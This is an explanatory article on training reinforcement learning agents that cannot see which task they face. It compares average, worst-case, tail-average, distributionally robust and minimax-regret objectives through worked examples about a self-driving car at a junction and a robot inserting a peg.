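# Training reinforcement learning agents that are not told their task: worst-case policies and excessive caution

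## What it means for an agent not to know its task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions from rewards. The agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a number that scores the outcome. Over many attempts, it comes to favour the actions that earn higher scores. The agent often has to act without knowing exactly which problem it faces. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024) gives some everyday examples: a recommender system lacks information about a new user's preferences, a treatment has to start before anyone has diagnosed the illness, and a robot has no label identifying its task.

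One response is to train the agent for the least favourable problem it might meet. This protects it in bad cases, but it can make the agent far too cautious in ordinary ones or cause training to fail. Weighing protection against caution requires a precise description of what the agent does not know, starting from the case where it knows everything.

### A single known task

The standard model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, builds it from these parts:

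- a set of states $S$ (where the robot's arm is, how fast the other car is moving) and a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward $r(s, a, s')$ for each such step;
- a distribution over starting states;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps off counts for about a third of its face value.

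"Markov" means that the current state and action settle the odds of the next state, so that knowing the earlier past adds nothing.

A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, while a history-dependent one also uses what happened before. The return is the total discounted reward of an episode, and since chance enters into it, the usual goal is to maximise its expected value:

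$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

In a single known MDP, some memoryless policy is always optimal. This is no longer true when the agent does not know which MDP it is in.

### A family of tasks with a hidden index

A task is one complete decision problem, with its own dynamics and rewards. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) defines a latent MDP as a collection of $M$ tasks that share their states and actions but may differ in everything else. Each episode starts with a random draw that picks task $m$ with probability $w_m$. The task stays the same until the episode ends, and the agent never sees the index $m$. The literature has many names for nearly the same object, including hidden-model MDP, multi-model MDP and contextual MDP. In a contextual MDP, the index is replaced by a parameter $c$, the context, which can be continuous, such as a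 mass or a coefficient of friction.

A latent MDP is a special case of a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a model in which the agent sees only part of the true state. Here the full state is the pair $(s, m)$. The agent observes $s$ but not $m$, which never changes. The pair obeys the Markov property, but $s$ alone does not, because past steps carry information about the task. For example, if a push five steps ago moved a box only slightly, the box is probably heavy, so the next push is less likely to move it far than the box's current position alone would suggest.

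A small example from Grand-Clément shows how much memory can help. From a starting state, one of two actions leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and the agent then returns to the start. The first action is the right one in task one, and the second is right in task two. A memoryless policy gets its best guarantee across both tasks by tossing a fair coin at every visit to the start, which earns $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, or about 2.37 at $\gamma = 0.9$. A history-dependent policy can toss the coin once, then keep repeating that action if it led to the good state or switch to the other if it didn't. This earns $\gamma\big(\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma^2/(1-\gamma^2)\big)$, about 4.29. An agent told the task from the outset would get 4.74, and the difference of 0.45 comes from the chance that the first guess is wrong.

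Kwon and colleagues note that, with $M$ equally likely tasks, the best memoryless policy earns at least $1/M$ of the average return of the best history-dependent policy. With two tasks, the coin-tossing policy earns 55 per cent, close to the minimum of 50 per cent.

Computing how best to use the past is hard, though. Even when every task is fully described, finding the exact optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, so nobody expects a fast general method. If the agent must also learn what the tasks are, Kwon and colleagues prove that some families require on the order of $(SA)^M$ episodes, where $S$ and $A$ are here the numbers of states and actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 64,000 for three tasks and about four billion for six. The problem becomes much easier when the tasks differ enough in their dynamics for the agent to tell them apart.

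### The peg and the other driver

Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, use a simulated robot arm that holds a peg of unknown size and must insert it into one of two boxes. The near box has a small hole, and the far box has a hole large enough for any peg. The arm receives a reward of 1 for each time step the peg is in a hole and 0 otherwise, so inserting the peg earlier earns more reward. An episode lasts 50 steps, which is only enough time to try one box.

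Some invented numbers make the conflict plain. Suppose that the near box takes 10 steps to reach and the far box 20, and ignore discounting:

| | Small peg | Large peg |
|---|---|---|
| Near box | 40 | 0 |
| Far box | 30 | 30 |

An arm that knew the peg's size would choose the near box for a small peg and the far box for a large one. Without that knowledge, it has to choose a box before it learns whether the peg fits, because only trying the hole reveals that. Xie and colleagues contrast this with a second unknown in the same problem, how far the arm moves for a given command, which it can work out after a handful of actions. An agent may therefore be able to resolve some of its unknowns before it commits, but not others.

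The second case is a self-driving car that has to pull out in front of another vehicle. It should wait if the other driver is aggressive and will not give way, and go if the driver is accommodating. Unlike in the peg example, the car gets evidence before it has to commit, because it can see the other vehicle speed up or slow down. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables*, use this setting to illustrate excessive caution. Their car, trained for the worst case, treats every driver as aggressive whatever it has just observed, so it waits for an empty road and blocks the traffic behind it. The car is a hypothetical example of what may happen, and does not show how often the failure occurs. The paper's own experiments used simulated control tasks and a football game.

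### Belief

What the car ought to carry along is a belief: a probability for each possible task, revised as observations come in. In a latent MDP with known ingredients, Bayes' rule gives the revision exactly. The belief starts from the weights $w_m$, adjusted for how likely each task makes the first state. After the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, receives reward $r_t$ and lands in $s_{t+1}$, the new belief in task $m$ is

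$$b_{t+1}(m) = \frac{b_t(m)\, P_m(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, R_m(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)}{\sum_k b_t(k)\, P_k(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, R_k(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)},$$

where $R_m$ is the probability of that reward in task $m$. In words: multiply the old probability of each task by how well that task predicted what just happened, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose that one driver in five is aggressive, that an aggressive driver speeds up on seeing the car edge forward with probability 0.9, and that an accommodating one does so with probability 0.3. The rewards are the same in both tasks and cancel. If the other vehicle speeds up, the belief that its driver is aggressive rises from 0.20 to

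$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.18}{0.42} \approx 0.43.$$

If it slows down at the next step, the belief drops to about 0.10, because the two kinds of driver slow down with probabilities 0.1 and 0.7. The hypothetical car in the traffic jam behaves as though this belief were always 1.

For an agent that maximises average return, the current state and the belief contain all the useful information in the history, so a policy needs only those two inputs. But the update rule cannot add information that the observations lack. While the arm carries its peg towards a box, a small peg and a large one would move the same way, so the factors cancel and the belief stays at its initial value. The rule also relies on the weights and the $P_m$ being correct, and in practice a designer has only estimates of them.

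### Average and worst case

Write $J_m(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in task $m$. The first of the two basic objectives is the average over tasks:

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, J_m(\pi).$$

The second drops the weights. The designer names an uncertainty set $U$, the set of tasks that the agent should be ready for, and maximises the return in the least favourable of them:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{m \in U} \; J_m(\pi).$$

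This is the worst-case or maximin objective. In the peg example it selects the far box, which guarantees 30 points, while the near box guarantees none. The average objective selects the near box when more than three quarters of the pegs are small. If 95 per cent are small, the near box averages 38, so the worst-case policy gives up an average of 8 points per episode to avoid a failure that would occur in one episode in twenty. Whether that is prudent or over-conservative depends on how bad a failed insertion is, which the table reflects only if the designer has included it in the rewards.

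The second objective is easiest to justify when nobody can defend a set of weights. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of experts on an endangered bird species who disagree about how the population behaves. Averaging their models would require ranking the experts by credibility, whereas optimizing for the worst case requires only the list of models. If the true model is in the set, the worst-case return is also a lower bound on the return the policy earns in reality, a guarantee that *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) uses. Grand-Clément points out that when the designer builds the set from random data, the bound holds with at least the probability that the set contains the true model.

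Both objectives can be written as weighted averages over tasks, but in the worst-case objective the weights are set by an imagined opponent who has seen the policy. For a fixed policy, the smallest of the $J_m(\pi)$ equals their smallest weighted average over all possible weights, because the average is lowest when all the weight is on the worst task. Bovy and colleagues use this equality to turn the choice of a worst model into the choice of a worst initial belief.

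The formula has two weaknesses. First, the minimum compares returns across tasks, so the rewards need a common scale. Bovy and colleagues warn that an expert who happens to write down large rewards can skew the result. Second, improving the return in any task other than the worst does not raise the minimum, which can keep the car waiting. Suppose waiting is the best reply to an aggressive driver, and the aggressive task is the worst for the car whatever it does. A car that watches and then pulls out for accommodating drivers will sometimes misread an aggressive one, and this lowers the minimum. The time it saves with other drivers adds nothing to the objective. An agent that can learn during the episode can therefore still be too cautious.

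### Where the worst-case objective came from

The worst-case formulation is older than its use for hidden tasks, and it first dealt with a narrower uncertainty, about transition probabilities. Grand-Clément traces it to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, but the modern theory dates from Iyengar (2005) and from Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). Both papers address the problem that planners estimate transition probabilities from limited data, then compute a policy as if the estimates were exact, and the result can be very sensitive to the errors. Iyengar's technical report *Robust dynamic programming* (2002) replaces each estimated distribution with a set of plausible ones, sized by statistical confidence regions, and assumes an adversary who sees the policy and picks the most harmful distribution. If the adversary can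 pick separately for each state and action, an assumption called rectangularity, the classical step-by-step computation still works. Nilim and El Ghaoui found that it then takes hardly more computation than the ordinary version, and in a path-planning example their robust strategy gave a much better worst-case travel time even with a crude guess at the level of uncertainty. Work on hidden tasks still optimizes for the worst case over a set, but the set contains different things. For Xie and colleagues its members are values of a physical parameter, each of which fixes a whole task; for Bovy and colleagues they are complete rival models, one of which holds for the entire episode. An adversary who must commit to one task is weaker than one who can choose again in every state, and the agent can learn something about a task that doesn't change.

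The designer of an agent that is not told its task must first choose the objective, because it determines what counts as a good policy. The objective can be average performance, worst-case performance, something between the two, or the shortfall from the best possible performance on each task. The designer must then choose the set of tasks, including how wide a range to cover and how freely the task may change within an episode. Training makes sense only after these choices, and it is difficult when the hardest tasks supply most of the data. If the agent's observations contain evidence about the task, the designer can let the agent infer it, but must then decide how far to trust the inference. Finally, the agent should be tested for needless caution as well as for failures.

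## Choosing between the average, the worst case and the worst few tasks

The objectives are easiest to compare on a single decision. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, a self-driving car is at a junction with another vehicle approaching. Nine drivers in ten are courteous and will let the car in, and one in ten is aggressive and will not. The car can go at once, wait for the road to clear, or edge forward and react to what the other driver does. The two middle columns give the expected return of each policy in each task.

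| | Courteous (0.9) | Aggressive (0.1) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −50 | 4 | −50 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge forward and react | 8 | −1 | 7.1 | −1 |

The car edges forward under the average objective, since 7.1 is the highest average. It waits under the worst-case objective, because waiting guarantees 1 and edging forward guarantees only −1. Waiting gives up 7 points with nine drivers in ten to save 2 points with the tenth. The car would still wait if only one driver in a million were aggressive, because the worst-case formula contains no probabilities.

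The average objective can lead to too much risk. If the car could not edge forward, it would drive straight out, because that scores 4 on average rather than 1, and it would lose 50 points with one driver in ten. The average objective also depends on the figure of 0.1 being correct. Two intermediate objectives reduce these problems. One averages over the worst few tasks, and the other takes the worst case over beliefs instead of tasks.

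### Averaging over the worst few tasks

The tail average at level α is the mean return over the worst fraction α of tasks. In finance it goes by the name of conditional value at risk, or CVaR. To compute it, rank the tasks from the lowest return to the highest, take them in that order until their probabilities add up to α, counting only as much of the last task as fits, and average over that portion. For rewards, the definition that Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, use becomes

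$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \max_z \Big[\, z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_m w_m \max\big(0,\; z - J_m(\pi)\big)\Big],$$

where the best $z$ is the return at the upper edge of the tail. At α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the worst case. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023) adopts it for agents that must adapt quickly to new tasks, on the grounds that the policy with the higher average return may be the less robust one in high-risk tasks. Conventions differ: some papers define the measure for costs, so that the tail holds the largest values, and some write 1 − α for α.

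For edging, any tail wider than 0.1 holds all the aggressive drivers and a share α − 0.1 of courteous ones, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{edge}) = \frac{0.1 \times (-1) + (\alpha - 0.1)\times 8}{\alpha} = 8 - \frac{0.9}{\alpha}.$$

This exceeds the 1 point from waiting once α is above 0.9/7, or about 0.13.

| α | Go | Wait | Edge forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 1 | 6.2 |
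| 0.2 | −20 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 0.15 | −30 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 or less | −50 | 1 | −1 |

A fairly cautious designer who looks only at the worst fifth of tasks would still let the car edge forward. But the effect of a given α depends on the task distribution. If only one driver in a hundred were aggressive, the switch would come at about α = 0.013, and α = 0.1 would no longer be equivalent to the worst case. It therefore makes little sense to copy an α from another problem without comparing the task distributions.

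The designer must also decide whether to take the tail over tasks or over episodes. Suppose the −50 for going is the average of a one-in-ten chance of a crash, with a return of −500, and a nine-in-ten chance of a return of 0. A car that always goes will then crash in 1 per cent of all episodes. At α = 0.01, its tail average is −50 over tasks but −500 over episodes. The tail over tasks uses each task's average return, which hides bad luck within a task, so a designer who cares about single crashes needs the tail over episodes.

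### The worst plausible belief

Distributionally robust optimisation keeps the probabilities but admits that they may be wrong. The designer names an ambiguity set $B$, a set of beliefs about which task the agent faces, and maximises the average return under the least favourable of them:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{b \in B} \; \sum_m b(m)\, J_m(\pi).$$

Let $q$ be the probability of an aggressive driver. Edging then averages $8 - 9q$, going averages $10 - 60q$, and waiting always earns 1. If $q is known only to lie in an interval, each policy's worst case is at the upper end, because a higher $q$ never raises its average. Going has the best worst case if the upper end is below 2/51 (about 4 per cent), edging if it is between 2/51 and 7/9 (about 78 per cent), and waiting if it is above 7/9.

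So the car's caution can depend on how much the designer knows. Suppose someone has watched 20 drivers at the junction and none was aggressive. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on $q$ is then about 14 per cent, and the robust choice is to edge forward. If they have watched 100 drivers and none was aggressive, the limit falls to about 3 per cent, and the robust choice is to go. The plain worst-case objective would make the car wait in both cases.

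Computing such a policy is harder when the agent makes more than one decision. Grand-Clément studies the case where the transition probabilities are redrawn at every step from a distribution that an adversary picks from the ambiguity set. If the set constrains each state separately, and under mild technical conditions, only the mean transition probabilities matter, so the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP that standard methods can solve. This reduction doesn't apply to a hidden task that stays fixed for the episode, because the agent can learn about the task and more than the mean matters.

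### What the tail average has to do with robustness

The two thresholds at the junction, α ≈ 0.13 and $q$ = 7/9, are the same threshold. The tail average at level α equals the worst average over all beliefs that raise no task's probability by more than a factor of 1/α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \min_b \Big\{ \sum_m b(m)\, J_m(\pi) \;:\; b(m) \le \frac{w_m}{\alpha} \text{ for every } m \Big\}.$$

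At α = 0.9/7, the opponent can raise the share of aggressive drivers from 0.1 to at most 0.1/α = 7/9. Without this cap, the minimum is the ordinary worst case.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved the corresponding result for whole episodes in a single MDP. Their adversary may multiply the transition probabilities at each step, but the product of the multipliers along any trajectory must not exceed a budget η. The highest expected cost this adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the cost at α = 1/η. A hidden task can be included by treating it as the first random draw of the episode.

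The adversary is much milder than a rectangular one because its budget covers the whole trajectory. Suppose α = 0.1 and a fault has a one-in-ten chance at each of two steps. Two faults in a row have probability 0.01, which the adversary can raise to 0.1 with its budget of 1/α = 10. A rectangular adversary with a factor of 10 at every step can make both faults certain. Chow and colleagues call the rectangular version very conservative because the worst can happen at every step.

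The equivalence means that edging, which has a tail average of 3.5 at α = 0.2, will earn at least 3.5 on average in any mix of drivers where neither type is more than five times as common as the designer assumed. However, Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that these perturbations multiply probabilities and therefore affect only events with nonzero probability. If the designer left cyclists out of the model, no value of α will account for them. A tail average over tasks also does not protect against errors in the model of a single task, such as wrongly assuming that aggressive drivers brake in time when the car edges forward.

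The equivalence also does not provide a reliable way to find the best policy. Chow and colleagues proposed a dynamic program that works backwards step by step from the end of the episode, tracking the remaining risk level alongside the state. They argued that it yields the optimal policy, and several later methods relied on this, including one for agents that hold beliefs over models. Hau and colleagues refuted the claim with a counterexample that needs only one decision and α = 0.5. The program can return a suboptimal policy no matter how finely one divides the risk levels.

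The error is in the order of moves. In the real problem, the designer fixes the policy and the adversary then spends the budget. But in the dynamic program, the agent picks its best action in each state after the adversary has split the budget between states, so the computed value can be higher than any actual policy achieves. The calculation is correct when the policy is fixed in advance, so it can still be used to check a policy. Dynamic programs that track the reward collected so far avoid this error, but they need a larger state space.

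Godbout and Durand construct an MDP in which no single policy is optimal for every starting risk level α, even if the policy can take its current risk level into account. They advise training a separate policy for each risk level of interest, so the designer should choose α before training begins.

### Deliberate pessimism with a mentor

Every objective so far needs a list of tasks, and that list may omit the tasks that would reveal the failures designers worry about most. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the most careful case for deliberately planning for the worst case in this situation. Their agent acts in one long run without resets. It assigns probabilities to a countable set of world models and updates them by Bayes' rule. Each model is a complete hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow from the agent's actions.

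At each step the agent ranks the models by their current probability and selects them from the top until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, say 0.95. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models. A higher β includes more models and makes the agent more pessimistic. Unlike the hypothetical car in the traffic jam, this agent can drop a bad hypothesis as evidence against it builds up.

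A pessimistic agent avoids anything new, so it never learns whether it would have been fine. Cohen and Hutter therefore supply a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe, who can choose the action on request. To decide whether to ask, the agent samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would get. It defers to the mentor if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

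Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has not yet happened. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

the agent never becomes the one to cause $E$ for the first time. Here $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability that the agent gives to the true world $\mu$, and $c_E$ is a positive constant that depends on $E$. Nobody has to tell the agent what $E$ is. The set of models only has to be rich enough to include one that can recognise it.

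The proof uses a hypothetical world that behaves exactly like the true one until $E$ happens, then gives zero reward forever. Before then, both worlds predict the same observations, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at $c_E$. If β is high enough, the hypothetical world remains among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

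The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The true world is in the agent's set of models, and the mentor's actual policy is in its set of mentor models.
- Observed rewards never fall below some positive minimum, which leaves zero for imagined disasters.
- A computation within set limits of time and memory can recognise $E$.
- The mentor does not cause the disaster. The theorem restrains only the agent.

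The guarantee has serious drawbacks. The product $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the twin. If that is one in a million and the designer wants 99 per cent assurance, β has to be 0.99999999. An agent that considers so many models may defer for a very long time, and the results about performance and deferring hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long that takes. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a period of mentor-led actions beforehand could raise $w(\mu)$, but this would not change $c_E$. They also acknowledge that the computation is intractable for all but very simple sets of models. The theorem covers good events as well as disasters, so the agent is equally unlikely to be the first to do something new and useful.

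A pessimistic agent can still do better than its mentor, however. In one of their examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only ½. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time at any level of β.

If the rule is applied to the junction without the mentor, the car goes for any β below 0.9, because the courteous model alone fills the quota. At 0.9 or above, the rule also includes the aggressive model, and the car waits. No value of β makes the car edge forward, which is the best policy on average and at most tail levels. The rule uses probabilities to choose which models to consider but not to weigh them, so it has the same flaw as the ordinary worst case, at least while there are few candidates. Cohen and Hutter themselves cite a 2003 experimental study by Gaskett, which found that extreme pessimism,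 where the agent expects the worst possible outcome of every action, did more harm than good.

### Irreversible harm and unknown odds

Much of the appeal of the average comes from repetition, since a car that loses 50 points at one junction can earn them back at others. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) addresses errors that no later performance can repair, such as a self-driving car's crash. It illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which. Most learning algorithms with guarantees would try both actions, but in this problem the agent cannot undo its first choice.

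Pessimism doesn't help in that problem, since both actions have the same worst case. It helps only if the agent has an option it knows is tolerable. At the junction that option is waiting, and for Cohen and Hutter's agent it is deferring to the mentor. Even a mentor may not be enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both if the mentor's behaviour comes from a class that is simple enough to learn.

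The 2025 paper builds on this by proving that an agent can approach the mentor's total reward while asking for help less and less often, even when some errors cannot be undone. It assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states. The guarantee improves slowly when states have many dimensions. With $n$ dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall after $T$ steps grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. At $n = 10$, halving the guaranteed shortfall per step takes about four million times as many steps.

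Plaut and colleagues also find a weakness in how Cohen and Hutter measure performance. Cohen and Hutter compare the agent with the mentor from whatever state the agent has reached, so an agent that has wrecked the car matches the mentor perfectly if the mentor could do no better from the same wreck. Protection against disaster therefore has to come entirely from the safety theorem, with its demanding β.

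Irreversibility alone does not justify the worst-case objective. If the designer can estimate the probability of the harm and score its severity, a large negative number in the table is enough, because maximising the average already steers the agent away from the harm. The difficulty is usually in estimating the probability. Suppose that the −1 for edging past an aggressive driver leaves out a small chance ε of a fatal crash, which the designer scores at −100,000 points. The average return from edging becomes 7.1 − 0.1 × ε × 100,000, and waiting is better once ε exceeds 0.00061, or about one in 1,600. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that ε is lower would take about 4,900 observed encounters with aggressive drivers and no crash. Until then, the worst case is a reasonable choice, because the average depends almost entirely on an unknown number, while waiting gives up a known 6.1 points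 per junction compared with edging.

The worst-case objective is reasonable when the harm is irreversible, nobody can measure its probability well enough without risking it, and the fallback is tolerable in every task. An ambulance carrying a dying patient fails the last condition because waiting may also be fatal. The objective then has to compare two disasters without accounting for which is more likely.

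Where no such harm is at stake, a poor estimate is often good enough. Edging has the highest average at the junction for every $q$ between about 4 and 78 per cent, so two experts who put the share of aggressive drivers at 5 and 50 per cent can still recommend the same policy. Their disagreement matters only if the plausible range includes a value at which the best policy changes and the wrong choice is much worse. An estimate can also become useless because the policy changes the frequency it measures. If local drivers learn that the car always gives way, more of them may push in, and last year's count will no longer be accurate. In both situations the designer can take the worst case over the range that remains plausible. This is the same as the ordinary worst-case objective only if the range includes $q = 1$, which at the junction would mean believing that every driver might be aggressive.

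## Comparing the agent with the best possible in each task

The worst-case objective fails when one task goes badly whatever the agent does. Suppose the designer adds a third task to the junction example, in which a lorry with failed brakes hits the car and every policy gets −100. Going, waiting and edging forward now all have a worst case of −100, so the objective rates them equally, regardless of how the car treats ordinary drivers.

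The same thing can happen in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. In one experiment, an adversary selected the mazes where the mouse scored lowest. Walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18 per cent of the ordinary training mazes, but in most settings such mazes made up about 80 per cent of the adversary's stock. The mouse did badly even in easy mazes, probably because it rarely received any reward to learn from.

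Regret corrects for this by comparing the agent with what was achievable. Write $J_m^*$ for the best expected return in task $m$ of any policy that knows the task. The regret of a policy $\pi$ is its shortfall from that, and the minimax regret objective makes the largest shortfall as small as possible:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_m(\pi) = J_m^* - J_m(\pi), \qquad \min_\pi \max_{m \in U} \mathrm{Regret}_m(\pi).$$

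In the lorry task the best return is −100, so every policy has zero regret and the task drops out of the comparison. The best returns in the other two tasks are 10 and 1, which gives these regrets:

| | Courteous | Aggressive | Lorry | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0 | 51 | 0 | 51 |
| Wait | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Edge forward | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Minimax regret selects edging, the policy that gathers information, without requiring an estimate of how many drivers are aggressive. It penalizes waiting, because waiting scores 9 points below the best possible with every courteous driver.

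Because minimax regret ignores probabilities, it can still select a policy with a lower average score. If only one driver in a hundred were aggressive, going would average 9.4 and edging 7.91, but minimax regret would still select edging. A statistics paper, *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026), describes a compromise that puts a weight λ on the rule with the best average under the designer's prior and the rest on the minimax-regret rule. The compromise achieves at least a fraction λ of the possible improvement in average regret, and adds at most a fraction λ of the best-average rule's extra worst-case regret. For example, with λ = 0.1, a car that goes straight out at one junction in ten and edges forward at the rest gains 0.15 points on average over always edging, while its maximum regret rises from 2 to 6.9.

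Regret also counts a missed gain the same as a loss. Edging has a regret of 2 with both kinds of driver, but the car earns 8 instead of 10 with a courteous driver and less than 0 with an aggressive one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that measuring against the optimum cannot separate suboptimal outcomes from harmful ones. It sets the threshold for harm at the value attained if nobody deploys the agent. If that value is 0 at the junction, waiting never does harm, and edging does a little harm when the other driver is aggressive.

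### Estimating regret during training

The junction table lists the best return for each task, but in a newly generated maze nobody knows it. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, use a second agent's score in its place. Their method, PAIRED, trains three policies together: the protagonist, which is the agent the designer wants; an antagonist, which attempts the same tasks; and an adversary, which builds them. Each round of maze training has four steps:

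1. The adversary places the starting point, the goal and then the obstacles, one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each make several attempts at the maze.
3. The program estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. A reinforcement learning update rewards the adversary and the antagonist for a larger gap, and the protagonist for a smaller one.

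The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents score zero. If faster solutions earn more reward, the gap between their scores is largest in the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. The mazes therefore get harder as the protagonist improves.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if the three policies reach an equilibrium in which the antagonist and the adversary together make the best possible reply to the protagonist's policy. Training may never reach such an equilibrium. In two hand-designed test mazes, PAIRED agents solved 40 per cent of their attempts at Labyrinth and 18 per cent at Maze. Agents trained against a return-minimising adversary solved 10 per cent at Labyrinth and none at Maze, and agents trained on randomly placed obstacles solved neither. These success rates are modest and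 come from five training runs per method, with ten attempts each.

Another of their theorems concerns tasks with a clear line between success and failure. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, and returns vary less within each class than between the two, minimax regret selects a policy that always succeeds where it can. But the theorem assumes that every achievable return belongs to one class or the other, and the expected return of a policy that acts at random can fall in between. In the example of the robot arm and its peg, the near box gives a return of 40, but only for a small peg, and the far box always gives 30. Always choosing the far box gives a maximum regret of 10. Choosing the near box a quarter of the time lowers this to 7.5, but the arm then fails with one large peg in four, which never happens if it always chooses the far box.

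The antagonist is also an imperfect measure of the best possible return. If a maze is solvable but too hard for both agents, comparing them can't distinguish it from an impossible one. A later method, robust prioritized level replay, doesn't use an antagonist. It draws tasks at random, keeps those with the highest estimated regret in a buffer and trains the agent only on these. One common estimate of regret uses the agent's best past return on a task in place of the best possible return.

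*No Regrets* (2024) attributes the weak results of regret-based training to poor estimates of this kind. In its simulated robot navigation tests, selecting tasks by the agent's failure rate worked as well as the paper's own method when the program drew only solvable tasks, for which the failure rate is close to true regret. When the program could also draw unsolvable tasks, selecting by failure rate did badly because it favoured them.

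### When some regret is unavoidable

Even a perfect estimate of regret compares the agent with a policy that knows the hidden task, and the agent may have no way to match that policy. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that, with a finite set of actions, the unavoidable regret is zero exactly when a single action is best in every situation consistent with the agent's observations. *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems* (2026) proves that, when no such action exists, the lowest achievable average regret shrinks exponentially with the number of observations. The agent can get evidence about its task from the other driver's behaviour, but it gets none from the peg until the peg touches a hole.

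Unavoidable regret in one task can bring back the indifference that using regret was meant to remove. Suppose the car sometimes reaches a fork where one lane is a dead end, and the car cannot tell which. The clear lane gives a reward of 10 and the dead end −10. Choosing at random gives an average reward of 0, so the regret is 10 whichever lane is clear, and no policy can guarantee less. Over the fork and the junction together, the maximum regret is then 10 whether the car waits at the junction or edges forward, so the objective no longer prefers edging forward.

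*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) calls the effect on training "regret stagnation". Its example mixes ordinary mazes with T-shaped corridors that have an invisible goal at one end. In a corridor, the agent gets 1 for guessing correctly and −1 otherwise, so its regret is 1 at best. The reward in a maze is at most 0.9, so even an agent that never solves one has a regret of no more than 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret therefore keeps choosing corridors, where the agent has nothing left to learn, over mazes, where it could still improve.

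Beukman and colleagues' remedy starts with ordinary minimax regret training. The second stage freezes the agent's behaviour in every history that could arise in the tasks the adversary has chosen so far. It then minimises the maximum regret over the remaining tasks by changing behaviour only in other histories. Further stages do the same until the adversary has chosen every task. Beukman and colleagues prove that the overall maximum regret stays at its minimum throughout, and that no stage raises the maximum regret over the remaining tasks. The car would keep tossing a coin at the fork, and in a later stage would learn to edge forward at the junction.

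An agent using minimax regret has to fix its whole plan in advance, because it does not carry a belief from one step to the next. A betting example from the same paper shows why minimising regret afresh after each observation fails. An agent sees a signal that identifies one of two tasks correctly 99 per cent of the time, and must then bet $100 on which task it faces. If it follows the signal, it gains $98 on average in either task, and its regret is $2. If it instead recalculates after seeing the signal, it treats both tasks as possible without assigning either a probability, so it tosses a coin and has a regret of $100.

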